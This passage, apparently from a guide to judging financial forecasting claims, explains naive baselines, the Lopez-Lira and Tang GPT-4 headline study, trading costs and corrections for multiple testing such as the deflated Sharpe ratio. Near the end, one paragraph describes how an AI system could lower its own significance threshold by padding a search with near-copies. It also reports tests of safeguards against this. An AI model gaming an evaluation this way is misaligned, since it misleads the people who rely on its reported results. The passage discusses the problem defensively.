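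$$\text{"accuracy"} = 100\% - \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|P_t - \hat{P}_t|}{P_t}$$

where $P_t$ is the actual price and $\hat{P}_t$ the forecast.

Tomorrow's price is nearly always close to today's, so a forecast that repeats today's price gets a high score when accuracy is measured as 100 per cent minus the average percentage error. If Bitcoin moves by 2 per cent on an average day, this forecast is 98 per cent accurate. Hourly forecasts score higher without any more skill. Typical moves shrink with the square root of the time interval, so the average hourly move is about 0.4 per cent and repeating the last price is about 99.6 per cent accurate.

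A model can also score highly while getting every direction wrong. Suppose the price is $100,000 today and $101,000 tomorrow. A model that forecast $99,500 for tomorrow predicted a fall when the price rose, and anyone who traded on it lost money. Yet its error is only 1.5 per cent, so by this measure it was 98.5 per cent accurate. Such forecasts look very good on a chart because their line almost overlaps the real price, trailing it by a day.

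The remedy is to report the error relative to the naive one. Baquero sets out the appropriate comparison for each task, which is today's price for a price forecast and zero return for a forecast of returns. For returns, researchers often use the out-of-sample $R^2$:

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat{r}_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - b_t)^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the actual return, $\hat{r}_t$ the model's forecast and $b_t$ the baseline's. Zero means that the model did no better than the baseline, and a negative value means it did worse. With the training average as baseline, Sarkar's ridge regression got −1.5 per cent and the LSTM −41.2 per cent. Nothing in that measure rewards a model for the fact that prices move slowly.

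Few models pass this comparison for cryptocurrencies. Baquero reports a study by Puoti, Pittorino and Roveri that tested twelve models, from classical statistics to neural networks, at horizons of one, seven and thirty days. Simple rules, such as extending the past trend in a straight line, consistently beat all the more complicated models.

### Fifty earnings forecasts recorded in advance

An accuracy claim is much harder to dismiss when the forecasts were recorded in advance and tested against a good baseline. *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows* (Roberts, 2026) describes such a test. In October 2026 Samaya, a financial AI start-up, told *Fortune* that it could predict company results better than Wall Street analysts. The magazine and the company then picked 50 large businesses due to report between 26 October and 5 November. At least a day before each release,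 Samaya supplied a forecast of the key figure, either earnings per share or revenue. Roberts compared it with the analysts' consensus, the average of their forecasts, as published by Bloomberg.

Samaya came closer than the consensus for 40 of the 50. For the software company Palantir, it forecast revenue of $2.30 billion against a consensus of $2.18 billion, and the actual figure was $2.31 billion. Its worst miss was the fast-food company Yum Brands, for which it forecast earnings of $1.42 a share against a consensus of $1.49, and the actual figure was $1.56. Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, noted that analysts tended to be more accurate on very big companies, which are covered by a lot of private research that Samaya mostly had not trained on.

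Samaya handed over its forecasts before the results came out, so neither look-ahead leakage nor a language model's memory of the outcome can explain the score. Coin-toss luck is also a very unlikely explanation, because if each forecaster had an even chance of being closer, 40 or more wins out of 50 would happen about once in 84,000 tries.

But an even chance is probably the wrong baseline here as well. Companies guide analysts towards figures that they can beat, and in recent years roughly three quarters of the companies in the S&P 500 have reported earnings per share above the consensus, with a somewhat lower share for revenue. A forecaster with no insight could add a cent to the consensus and be closer than the consensus every time a company beat it. At a beat rate of 75 per cent, this rule would win 40 or more times out of 50 about one time in four. At 65 per cent, it would do so about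 one time in 60. The count alone therefore can't distinguish Samaya's forecasts from this rule without the beat rate for these 50 companies.

The individual forecasts are better evidence. Samaya forecast $34.52 billion of revenue for Verizon, below the consensus of $34.77 billion, and the actual figure was lower still, at $34.31 billion. It also went below the consensus for Yum Brands and was wrong. A forecaster who only ever raised the consensus slightly would not have made either forecast. Roberts reports that most of the wins were by a considerable margin, whereas adding a cent to the consensus would win by only a cent. A tougher benchmark would be the consensus plus each company's average past surprise, and it would be interesting to see how many of the 40 wins would remain against it.

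The test covers one season, and its 50 results are correlated, much like forecasts for many stocks on the same day. If the economy was stronger in the summer than analysts had assumed, a slightly more optimistic forecaster would have won across many companies at once.

Besides, these are forecasts of earnings, and a share price depends on how the result compares with what investors expected. Investors know that most companies beat the published consensus, so part of a typical beat is in the price before the announcement. Samaya may well have found a real edge over analysts, but the test did not measure whether anyone could make money from it.

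### From hit rate to profit

The earlier example of an index that moves 0.7 per cent a day generalises to any hit rate $p$ and any average move $m$. For a trader who stakes the same amount every day, the average gain per day is

$$pm - (1-p)m = (2p-1)m$$

For returns that follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average move is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. The trader's daily results scatter by nearly the same $\sigma$ as the market, so the daily Sharpe ratio is about $0.8(2p-1)$. Multiplying by the square root of 252 gives the yearly figure:

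$$S_{\text{year}} \approx 12.7\,(2p-1)$$

Volatility cancels out, so a hit rate of 53 per cent gives a Sharpe ratio near 0.8 in calm and volatile markets alike, and 55 per cent gives about 1.3. Small edges are valuable when a trader can use them every day, which is why a claim of 65 per cent should be met with suspicion. It implies a ratio of nearly 4, and the 87.6 per cent in the Twitter mood study implies about 12.

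Trading costs can cancel the profit from a small edge in accuracy. With an average daily move of 0.8 per cent, a model that is right 53 per cent of the time earns 0.048 per cent a day before costs. If opening and closing the position costs 0.05 per cent, the model loses money.

| True accuracy | Average gain per day | Yearly Sharpe ratio | Gain after a daily cost of 0.05% | Sharpe ratio after costs |
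|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.016% | 0.25 | −0.034% | −0.54 |
| 53% | 0.048% | 0.76 | −0.002% | −0.03 |
| 55% | 0.080% | 1.27 | 0.030% | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.160% | 2.57 | 0.110% | 1.76 |

A strategy breaks even at an accuracy of $0.5 + c/2m$, where $c$ is the cost of opening and closing a position and $m$ is the average size of the price move. For a move of 0.8 per cent, the break-even accuracy is 53.1 per cent if the cost is 0.05 per cent, and 62.5 per cent if the cost is 0.2 per cent. Shorter horizons require higher accuracy because the moves are smaller but the cost is the same. For Bitcoin, with an average daily move of 2 per cent and a cost of 0.1 per cent, a daily forecaster needs an accuracy of 52.5 per cent to break even, and an hourly forecaster needs about 62 per cent.

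A trader can reduce costs by holding a position until the forecast changes. If it changes every other day on average, trading costs are half those assumed above, and 53 per cent accuracy gives a Sharpe ratio of almost 0.4 after costs.

Sarkar tried a version of this on S&P 500 companies. The original strategy bought the fifth of shares with the highest forecasts, sold short the lowest fifth, and revised its holdings every five days. The revised strategy used the same forecasts but kept a share it had bought until it left the top half, and kept a short position until the share left the bottom half. This roughly halved the volume of trading. In the years 2016 to 2022, it raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.29 to 0.37 at a cost of 0.05 per cent for each purchase or sale, and from −0.05 to 0.14 at a cost of 0.1 per cent.

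All this assumes that the model gains as much on average when it is right as it loses when it is wrong, which often isn't true. If the average winning day gains $W$ and the average losing day loses $L$, the strategy breaks even before costs at an accuracy of $L/(W+L)$. A model that is right on 60 days out of 100 but gains 0.5 per cent on each of them and loses 1 per cent on each of the other 40 is down 10 per cent before costs. A model that is right on only 40 days, but gains 2 per cent on each and loses 1 per cent on each of the other 60, is up 20 per cent.

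Both patterns are common. A strategy that bets on small price swings reversing wins often but occasionally takes a large loss when a move keeps going. A strategy that follows trends loses a little most of the time and makes its profit in a few long runs. Bitcoin's returns have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are far more common than a normal distribution predicts, so a handful of days can affect profit more than hundreds of correct calls, even though the hit rate counts every day equally.

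### A 90 per cent hit rate that nobody could trade

The best-known claim for language models in this field involves several of these problems. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 about 159,000 company-headline pairs and asked whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. The headlines covered 4,123 US companies and ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training cutoff. Good news ("yes") scored +1, bad news ("no") scored −1 and "unknown" scored 0. Each day they formed a portfolio that bought the shares with positive scores and sold short those with negative ones.

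The current version of the paper, from October 2025, reports hit rates of 93.3 per cent for overnight news and 88.8 per cent for news during the trading day. People often quote this as "ChatGPT predicts stocks with 90 per cent accuracy", but two details change its meaning.

For overnight news, Lopez-Lira and Tang measured the return from the previous day's close to the next morning's open. The headline appeared between the two, so only someone who held the shares before the news could have earned that return. The paper calls the reaction non-tradable and mentions an insider as the sort of person who might exploit it. GPT-4 showed a real ability to tell from a headline how investors would react, but the price had already moved by the open.

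Lopez-Lira and Tang count a hit as a day on which the whole portfolio made money, not as a correct call on a single headline. Averaging over many shares turns a modest edge into a very high proportion of winning days. Suppose that a model is right on 60 per cent of single headlines and that the average move in the forecast direction is a quarter of the moves' standard deviation. A portfolio of 36 such positions, if they move independently, makes a profit on 93 per cent of days. Lopez-Lira and Tang chose the portfolio measure so that each day counts equally, but it isn't comparable with the directional accuracy of a model that forecasts one index.

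The hit rate for overnight news was 58 per cent over the period a trader could have captured, from the first market open after the news to that day's close. For news during the day it was 55 per cent. A reasonable baseline is 50 per cent, because the portfolio holds both long and short positions and so gets little help from a generally rising market. Over some 670 trading days, the gap between 58 and 50 per cent is well outside the margin of error. The average gain on overnight news was 0.34 per cent a day, with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before costs. This is among the better evidence that a language model can find information in the news that prices have not fully absorbed.

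The hit rates are a poor guide to returns, though. News during the day had the lower hit rate, 55 per cent, but the higher average gain, 0.50 per cent. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and DistilBART, were both right on 56 per cent of days, but GPT-3.5 earned 0.29 per cent a day and DistilBART 0.14 per cent. Lopez-Lira and Tang attribute GPT-3.5's high return to its short positions, which averaged only six stocks a day, so a few large moves had a large effect.

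Whether the strategy is usable again depends on trading costs. The portfolio replaced nearly all of its holdings every day, with a turnover of about 190 per cent. The cumulative gain over the whole period was around 700 per cent without costs, more than 300 per cent at a round-trip cost of 0.05 per cent, and more than 100 per cent at 0.1 per cent. At 0.2 per cent the strategy lost money, because trading cost 0.38 per cent a day, more than the 0.34 per cent it earned before costs.

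The effect is also largest among small companies, whose shares cost the most to trade. For them, a switch from a bad to a good score was associated with an extra return of almost 1 per cent over the following day, compared with 0.17 per cent for other companies. Small companies' shares are traded less, so a large order pushes the price against the buyer, and a flat charge of 0.05 or 0.1 per cent probably understates the cost of trading them.

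Finally, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suspect that investors had begun to use the same models, though they call the evidence only suggestive. The decline is consistent with Dehkordi and colleagues' finding that, in 2025 and 2026, readings of the morning's news had essentially no relation to price changes after the open. However, they studied the large companies in the S&P 500, where the effect had been weak all along.

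### Significant but unprofitable

Rehan Arain and Stephen Snudden (2025), as summarised by Baquero, tested whether a statistical edge in forecasting Bitcoin produces a profit. For each of twelve indices that might predict Bitcoin's daily return, they built a vector autoregression, a model that forecasts Bitcoin from its own past values and those of the index. They made forecasts from October 2021 to February 2024, using only data available at the time, and then traded on them.

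Several of the predictors improved the forecasts by a statistically significant amount but made no money. Only two of the twelve, a US dollar index and the Shanghai Composite Index, gave significant excess profits, and only in periods of large price swings. The break-even formula plausibly explains why large swings mattered, since doubling the average move halves the edge a trader needs to cover a fixed cost.

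Even the two successes could be luck. If all twelve predictors had been worthless, and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking profitable anyway, two or more would have looked profitable about one time in eight.

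## Choosing the best of many models on the same data

Arain and Snudden reported all twelve of their Bitcoin predictors, so a reader can allow for the chance that the two successes were luck. Many model builders report only their best result. A trial is one version of a model scored on a given set of data. When someone runs many trials and publishes the highest score, that score is partly due to luck, so it is too high even if every step of its calculation is correct.

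### The best of a hundred guessers

Suppose 100 models guess the market's direction at random on the same 250 trading days. Each model's accuracy has a standard error of 3.16 percentage points around 50 per cent. About five of the models will score above 55 per cent and pass a one-year test at the 5 per cent level, and the best will score about 58 per cent.

The 58 per cent comes from the theory of extreme values. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $x$. The largest of $N$ independent draws is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^N$. For large $N$ this comes close to a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail. Its location is the level that one draw in $N$ exceeds, $a = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$. Its scale $b$ is the further distance over which the chance of exceeding the level shrinks by a factor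 of $e$, about 2.718, so $a + b = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/(Ne))$. The mean of a Gumbel distribution is $a + \gamma b$, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Putting these together gives the approximation that Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, apply to trading strategies:

$$E_N \approx a + \gamma b = (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\,(a+b)$$

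For $N = 100$, $a$ is 2.33 and $a+b$ is 2.68, which gives $0.423 \times 2.33 + 0.577 \times 2.68 = 2.53$. The best of 100 guessers therefore scores about 2.53 standard errors above 50 per cent, or about 8 percentage points over 250 days.

| Unskilled models tried | Expected best, in standard errors | Expected best accuracy, 250 days | Expected best accuracy, 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
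| 10 | 1.57 | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 58.0% | 54.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 60.3% | 55.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 62.2% | 56.1% |

The first few trials inflate the expected best score the most. Ten trials raise it by 5 points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 trials adds only 2 more.

Searching also tends to hide real skill. If one of the 100 models had a true accuracy of 53 per cent and the other 99 were guessing, the skilled model would have the highest score over 250 days only about 8 per cent of the time, and the builder would otherwise publish one of the guessing models.

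### Where the trials hide

Few people plan to test 100 models, but the number grows quickly because the choices multiply. Someone building a sentiment-based forecaster might try four sentiment dictionaries (lists of words graded as positive or negative), five smoothing windows and five lengths of price history, which makes 100 versions. Seven settings with two options each make 128.

People often run trials without recognizing them as trials. Rewording a language model's prompt to see whether the score improves is a trial. So is moving the start of the test window past a bad month. Retraining a neural network with a different random seed, the number that sets its starting weights, is also a trial, because changing the seed alone can raise or lower the score by several points. Someone who tests twenty cryptocurrencies and presents the best result has run at least twenty trials, and every version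 abandoned before publication also counts. The Twitter mood study compared eight versions of its model on the same 15 days.

Bailey and colleagues show how trying many settings can make a strategy with no skill look good. Their example looks for a good time of the month to trade and has four settings: the day to enter, the number of days to hold, the loss at which to give up, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. They ran all 8,800 combinations on 1,000 days of prices from a random walk, in which each move is independent of the past, so no combination could have any skill. The best one entered on the eleventh business day of the month and held for four days. Its yearly Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a significance test that ignored the other 8,799 combinations gave a probability of less than 1 per cent that its true ratio was below zero.

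Different people can also run the trials. Bailey and colleagues describe an old fraud in which a manager emails a market forecast to a large list, telling half the recipients that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the manager drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the split with the rest. After ten months, one recipient in 1,024 has seen ten correct forecasts in a row and doesn't know about the wrong ones sent to others. Social media can produce the same result without fraud. If a thousand hobbyists each test one Bitcoin model and only those with the best scores post them, the posts will look impressive even though nobody ran more than one trial.

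### How a test set turns into training data

Setting aside a test period helps only while the builder doesn't act on its results. Suppose the first version scores 51 per cent on the test data. The builder adds a feature, the score rises to 53 per cent, and the feature stays. The next change lowers the score, so the builder undoes it. After fifty rounds, the builder's choices have fitted the model to those particular days, even though the software never trained on them.

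Combining the models that did well inflates test accuracy more than picking one winner. If we keep the fifty or so of the 100 guessers that scored above 50 per cent on the 250 test days, each is right on about 52.5 per cent of those days on average. Because their errors are largely independent, a majority vote among them is right on about 64 per cent of the test days, but only about half the time on any other 250 days.

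*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), by the same four authors, argues that a held-out period is often weak protection in finance. The data are usually public, so the researcher may have used them before. Even researchers who haven't used them will remember how the market behaved. Anyone designing a model today knows that share prices crashed in March 2020 and recovered quickly, and can hardly avoid choosing settings that would have worked then. A held-out score also isn't adjusted for how many versions the researcher tried before reporting it. A sealed holdout is meant to weaken these objections, because the tester opens the data only once, after the model is final.

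### Raising the bar

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, requires each of $N$ tests to pass at $0.05/N$. If each test has a chance $\alpha$ of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is at most $N\alpha$, so this threshold keeps the overall risk at or below 5 per cent. For 100 models the threshold is 0.0005, or 3.29 standard errors, so over 250 days the best model needs an accuracy of 60.4 per cent instead of 55.2. For Arain and Snudden's twelve predictors, each p-value would have to be below 0.0042.

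The rule holds however the trials are related, but it is too strict when they are similar, because fifty near-copies of one model don't have fifty separate chances to score well by luck.

Bailey and colleagues turn the expected maximum around to ask how long a backtest must be for a given number of trials. Over $y$ years, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about $1/\sqrt{y}$ when the true ratio is zero, so the best of $N$ unskilled strategies has an expected ratio of $E_N/\sqrt{y}$. Solving for $y$ gives the minimum backtest length:

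$$y_{\min} \approx \left(\frac{E_N}{S_{\max}}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{S_{\max}^2}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest ratio the tester is willing to see from luck alone. They give the example of five years of data, for which a researcher should try no more than 45 independent versions if $S_{\max}$ is 1. The figure is right: $E_{45}$ is 2.24, and its square is 5.0. The simpler bound on the right gives 7.6 years, so it is quite loose. The paper adds that beyond 45 versions a researcher is "almost guaranteed" to find a strategy with a ratio of 1 and no skill, which overstates the result. The *average* best ratio is 1 at that point, and the best of 45 unskilled strategies exceeds it about 44 per cent of the time.

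The same reasoning applies to directional accuracy. To keep the expected best score of $N$ guessers at or below 55 per cent, a test needs about $100E_N^2$ days, which is 250 days for 10 models, 640 for 100 and 1,060 for 1,000. These are minimums because the best score in any one test can still exceed 55 per cent by chance.

### Testing the winner against resampled luck

In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000), Halbert White proposed a test that allows for similarity between the models. He notes that a market usually has only one history, so researchers can hardly avoid reusing the same data. His test checks whether the best model beats a benchmark by more than the best of many useless models would.

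For each model $k$ and each day, the tester calculates how much smaller the model's loss was than the benchmark's, as in the Diebold–Mariano test. The average of these differences over $n$ days is $\bar{f}_k$, and the test statistic is the largest of them, scaled by $\sqrt{n}$:

$$M = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar{f}_k$$

The tester then uses the block bootstrap to build an artificial history, drawing the same days for every model. In this history each model has a new average, $\bar{f}_k^*$. Subtracting the original average removes any real or apparent superiority and leaves only noise:

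$$M^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar{f}_k^* - \bar{f}_k)$$

Repeating this about a thousand times shows how large the best score tends to be when no model is better than the benchmark. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which $M^*$ is at least as large as $M$. Because all models are scored on the same resampled days, near-copies get similar scores and add little to the maximum, which is the test's advantage over the Bonferroni correction. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White) used the test to judge technical trading rules, which give buy and sell signals from past prices.

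The subtraction in White's test treats every model as exactly as good as the benchmark, including hopeless ones. A poor model with volatile results then adds large random swings to $M^*$, and a good model has to beat those too. Someone could even make a good result look insignificant by adding enough bad models to the list. Peter Hansen addressed this weakness in 2005 with his test of superior predictive ability.

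Hansen made two changes. He divided each model's average by its own standard error, so that erratic models no longer dominate the maximum. He also stopped resetting a model's average to match the benchmark's if the model trails the benchmark by more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors, which is about 1.85 for 250 days. Those models keep their poor averages in the artificial histories, so they seldom produce the maximum.

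Both tests need the daily results of every model tried. A tester who includes only the ten best of 1,000 models gets a p-value that is far too small.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

For a reader who has only the winner's returns and some facts about the search, Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a correction for trading strategies. It estimates how high the best Sharpe ratio would be by luck, and then the probability that the winner's true ratio is above zero once that luck is allowed for. The first part is the threshold

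$$S_0 = \sqrt{V}\,E_N$$

where $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all $N$ trials. A search that produced widely scattered results had more room for a lucky extreme. The second part is

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(\hat{S} - S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - g_3\hat{S} + \frac{g_4-1}{4}\hat{S}^2}}\right)$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the winner's ratio per day, $T$ is the number of days, $g_3$ is the skewness of its returns and $g_4$ their kurtosis. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis is high when extreme days are common. Either one raises the denominator for a profitable strategy, so a strategy that makes small steady gains and occasionally crashes gets less credit for the same ratio. By convention a strategy passes if the result is above 0.95. With a single trial there is no luck from selection to remove and the threshold is zero, which is the mathematical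 argument for fixing one hypothesis in advance.

Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied this to strategies found by a language model. The system asked GPT-4.1 for 100 complete trading strategies covering 453 large US companies, giving it a fixed set of market signals, ways to combine them, and hints such as "momentum" or "low volatility". It automatically logged every strategy it tested, so the number of trials was known to be exactly 102, including the comparison strategies. The search used prices from 2017 to 2021 and no data from 2022 to 2025.

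The best strategy bought shares that had recently done badly on one price indicator, weighted by unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio in the search period was 1.69, against 1.15 for holding the shares. This exceeded the threshold $S_0$ of 1.21 by 0.48, just over one standard error for five years of data, and the deflated ratio was 0.86, short of 0.95. In the later years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it gained 4.7 per cent in total, while holding the shares gained 40.8 per cent.

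A search with Claude Sonnet 5 produced a best ratio of 0.44, which fell to −0.33 in the later period. Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 all settled on the same kind of strategy. It made money in the later years each time, but none of the five passed the deflated test. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a stronger one might find more. But a stronger model can also run far more trials, and readers need the log to discount for them.

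The correction accounts only for selection, not for look-ahead leakage. Gençay also tested a strategy that could see the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a deflated ratio of 1.00, the highest possible score.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Instead of correcting the winner's score, one can ask whether picking the winner works at all. If the version that did best in one part of the data usually does badly in another part, the selection process is choosing noise. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* measures this by a method called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

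1. Put the daily profit or loss of all $N$ versions into a table with one column per version and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks of equal length, usually 16.
3. Choose half of the blocks as the selection half. The other eight form the checking half. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 blocks out of 16.
4. Find the version with the highest Sharpe ratio, or any other score, in the selection half.
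5. Rank that version against all the others in the checking half, and divide its rank by $N+1$ to get $\omega$, a number between 0 (worst) and 1 (best).
6. Calculate $\lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$, which is negative when the winner lands below the median.
7. Repeat for all 12,870 splits. The share of splits in which $\lambda$ is zero or less is the probability of backtest overfitting.

For directional accuracy, the table would hold hits and misses instead of profits. If past winners are no better than the other versions, the probability of overfitting is around 50 per cent. For the 8,800 trading rules tested on the random walk, it was 55 per cent, even though the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Bailey and colleagues then added a real effect to a second random series by raising the returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule had a similar Sharpe ratio, 1.54, but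 the probability of overfitting was 13 per cent.

They also ran simulations in which 99 of 100 strategies had a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over 1,000 days and the last had real merit. When its ratio was 1, the probability of overfitting was still 70 to 80 per cent, because one of the 99 often looked better in the selection half. Doubling the record to 2,000 days lowered it to between 40 and 50 per cent. When the good strategy's ratio was 2, the probability was only 10 to 20 per cent. (These figures lean high, since a strategy whose total over the whole period is fixed at zero must lose in one half whatever it gains in the other.)

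The number is also high when all versions are good and nearly identical, because the winner's rank is then arbitrary. A low value isn't evidence of profit. In Gençay's search with GPT-4.1, it was 0.01 because the winner stayed ahead of the other 101 versions, most of which were losing money, even as its advantage over holding the shares disappeared.

### What happened to the winners afterwards

The largest direct test of backtests used trading algorithms written by members of the public on Quantopian, a website that has since closed. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with their performance over at least six months of market data from after the algorithms were finished. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later results. This is partly because the later results were noisy. A Sharpe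 ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so nothing could have predicted it well. The paper also found that the more backtests an author had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest. Noise in the later results doesn't explain this pattern, but one would expect it if the extra trials mostly added luck.

Professionals have the same problem. Alpha Architect (2018), a US investment firm, summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and marketed to clients. The median strategy performed 73 per cent worse in live trading than in its backtest.

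For academic research the decline is smaller. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors of share returns from 80 published studies. For each predictor they bought the fifth of shares that it ranked highest and sold short the fifth that it ranked lowest, then followed the returns through three periods:

| Period | Average return per month |
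|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

They compared each predictor with its own earlier record and estimate that returns fell by 26 per cent after the sample ended and by 58 per cent after publication. The 26 per cent is an upper limit for the effect of luck and selection, because an average of 56 months passed between the end of the sample and publication, and some investors probably read drafts and began trading on them in that time, which would also have reduced returns. They estimate that publication itself caused the further drop of 32 percentage points. Returns fell less for predictors concentrated in shares that are costly or risky to trade, which fits the idea that traders removed the easy profits.

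Selection can therefore account for at most about a quarter of the average published return, and the rest was real when the researchers measured it. However, these studies had an average sample of 27 years and had to pass peer review. Luck can inflate a forecaster's results far more in a one-year test.

Newer predictors seem to decay faster. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper from the investment firm CFM, finds that the loss in Sharpe ratio after the original sample is 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. According to the paper, this could be because more money is now traded on each published idea or because cheaper computing lets researchers run more trials. But variables directly related to overfitting, such as the number of operations needed to calculate a signal, also help to predict the decline.

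### How high the threshold should be

Finance researchers traditionally accept a predictor if its t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is above about 2. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted at least 316 factors that researchers had tested to explain share returns, and argued that the usual threshold makes no sense after so much searching. They proposed a threshold of 3.0 for any new factor, and concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. For a model that forecasts one index every day, a t-statistic of 3.0 requires an accuracy of 59.5 per cent over one year, or 54.7 per cent over 1,000 days.

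Others think this throws away too much. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, studied 156 portfolios built on published predictors and estimated that correcting for publication bias lowers their returns by only 12 per cent. Returns vary more across predictors than luck could produce, so many of the effects must be real. By their estimate, a threshold of 1.8 is enough for predictors that can get through journal review.

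Researchers disagree partly about what a correction should control. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false discovery, while another approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false. The usual procedure for this, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05k/N$, and accepts the first $k$ findings. It becomes more lenient when many tests succeed. If researchers test 1,000 worthless factors, about 50 will pass at the 5 per cent level. If 300 of 1,000 factors pass, no more than about 50 of them are likely to be luck, so at least five in six are likely to be real.

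*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* applies this logic to a simulation of Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own model. The traditional threshold of 1.96 gives a false discovery rate of 8.8 per cent, and raising it to 2.3 lowers the rate to 5 per cent. The further increase to 3.0 reflects caution. *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2022) argues that published results can't settle whether the threshold should rise, stay the same or even fall, because results that miss the existing threshold often go unpublished and researchers have to guess how many there were.

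These arguments for leniency depend on a good share of the tested ideas being real. That is plausible for predictors that economists had reasons to propose, but much less so for a thousand automatically generated variations on a Bitcoin model. A fixed threshold also does little against a large automated search. *Beyond Prompting* (2026), which describes an AI system that looks for new factors, requires a t-statistic above 3.0 to allow for what it calls "thousands of implicit regressions". Among 1,000 worthless, independent factors, two or three would pass that threshold in one direction or the other, and the number grows with the size of the search.

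### Unknown and correlated trials

All the corrections based on the number of trials need an accurate count, and Bailey and colleagues note that researchers almost never report one. Automatic logging solves part of the problem because software can record every backtest it runs, but it can't record what the builder already knew. A language model asked for trading ideas will suggest momentum because researchers spent decades testing thousands of ideas and wrote about the ones that worked. Gençay's log records 102 trials, but the true number behind a momentum strategy is arguably much larger.

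When the number of models tried is unknown, a reader can estimate how many it would take to reach the reported score by luck. A score of 58 per cent over 250 days is about what the best of 100 independent guessers would get, and a builder could easily have tried that many models. A score of 65 per cent over the same period is 4.7 standard errors above 50, which only about one guesser in a million would reach. Selection alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and a leak or a wrong baseline is more probable.

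Correlation between trials lowers the best result expected by chance. The best of the 8,800 random-walk rules had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 over four years, or about 2.5 standard errors. If the rules had been independent, the expected best would have been about 3.8 standard errors. A best result of 2.5 is typical of only 100 independent trials. The rules overlap heavily because, for example, one that enters on the eleventh day and holds for four days makes nearly the same trades as one that enters that day and holds for five.

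In a follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay measured this for searches by language models. Each search tested about 100 strategies, but their returns amounted to only 6 to 8 independent streams by one measure and 10 to 32 by another. Over 250 days, the best of 7 independent guessers is expected to reach 54.4 per cent accuracy, and the best of 100 is expected to reach 58 per cent, so a correction based on the raw number of strategies may be several percentage points too strict.

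Using the smaller number has its own risk, because whoever runs the search can influence it. The threshold in the deflated Sharpe ratio depends on the number of trials and on how widely their results vary. Adding a strategy with an average score lowers the threshold, because it reduces the spread of results by more than it raises $E_N$, the part that depends on the number of trials. At 100 trials, the spread falls by about 0.5 per cent and $E_N$ rises by about 0.1 per cent. An AI system that must clear the threshold could therefore lower it by testing many near-copies with average scores. When Gençay added thirty such copies to the records of real searches, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18 in yearly Sharpe ratio. Setting a minimum for the spread removed most of the effect, and never letting the threshold fall removed all of it.

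Gençay ran 37 searches in which a strategy had to clear the threshold to be reported, and 36 of them found none that did. The one strategy that passed had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 in later years, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Another 16 searches without the threshold each produced a strategy, and none of those had a later ratio clearly above zero either. The threshold may have been right every time, but the typical interval extended 0.9 on either side of the estimate, too wide to rule out a moderately good strategy, and Gençay didn't plant any real effects to test whether the threshold would reject them.

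Simple arithmetic suggests that a Bonferroni correction would often reject a good model. A model with a true accuracy of 55 per cent passes an ordinary one-year test 47 per cent of the time. If it is one of 100 candidates and has to meet the Bonferroni threshold of 60.4 per cent, it passes about 4 per cent of the time. With 1,000 days of data, the threshold drops to 55.2 per cent and the model passes about 45 per cent of the time. A builder who tries 100 versions therefore needs roughly four times as much data to keep the same chance of recognising a good one.

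## How future information enters the data and the backtest

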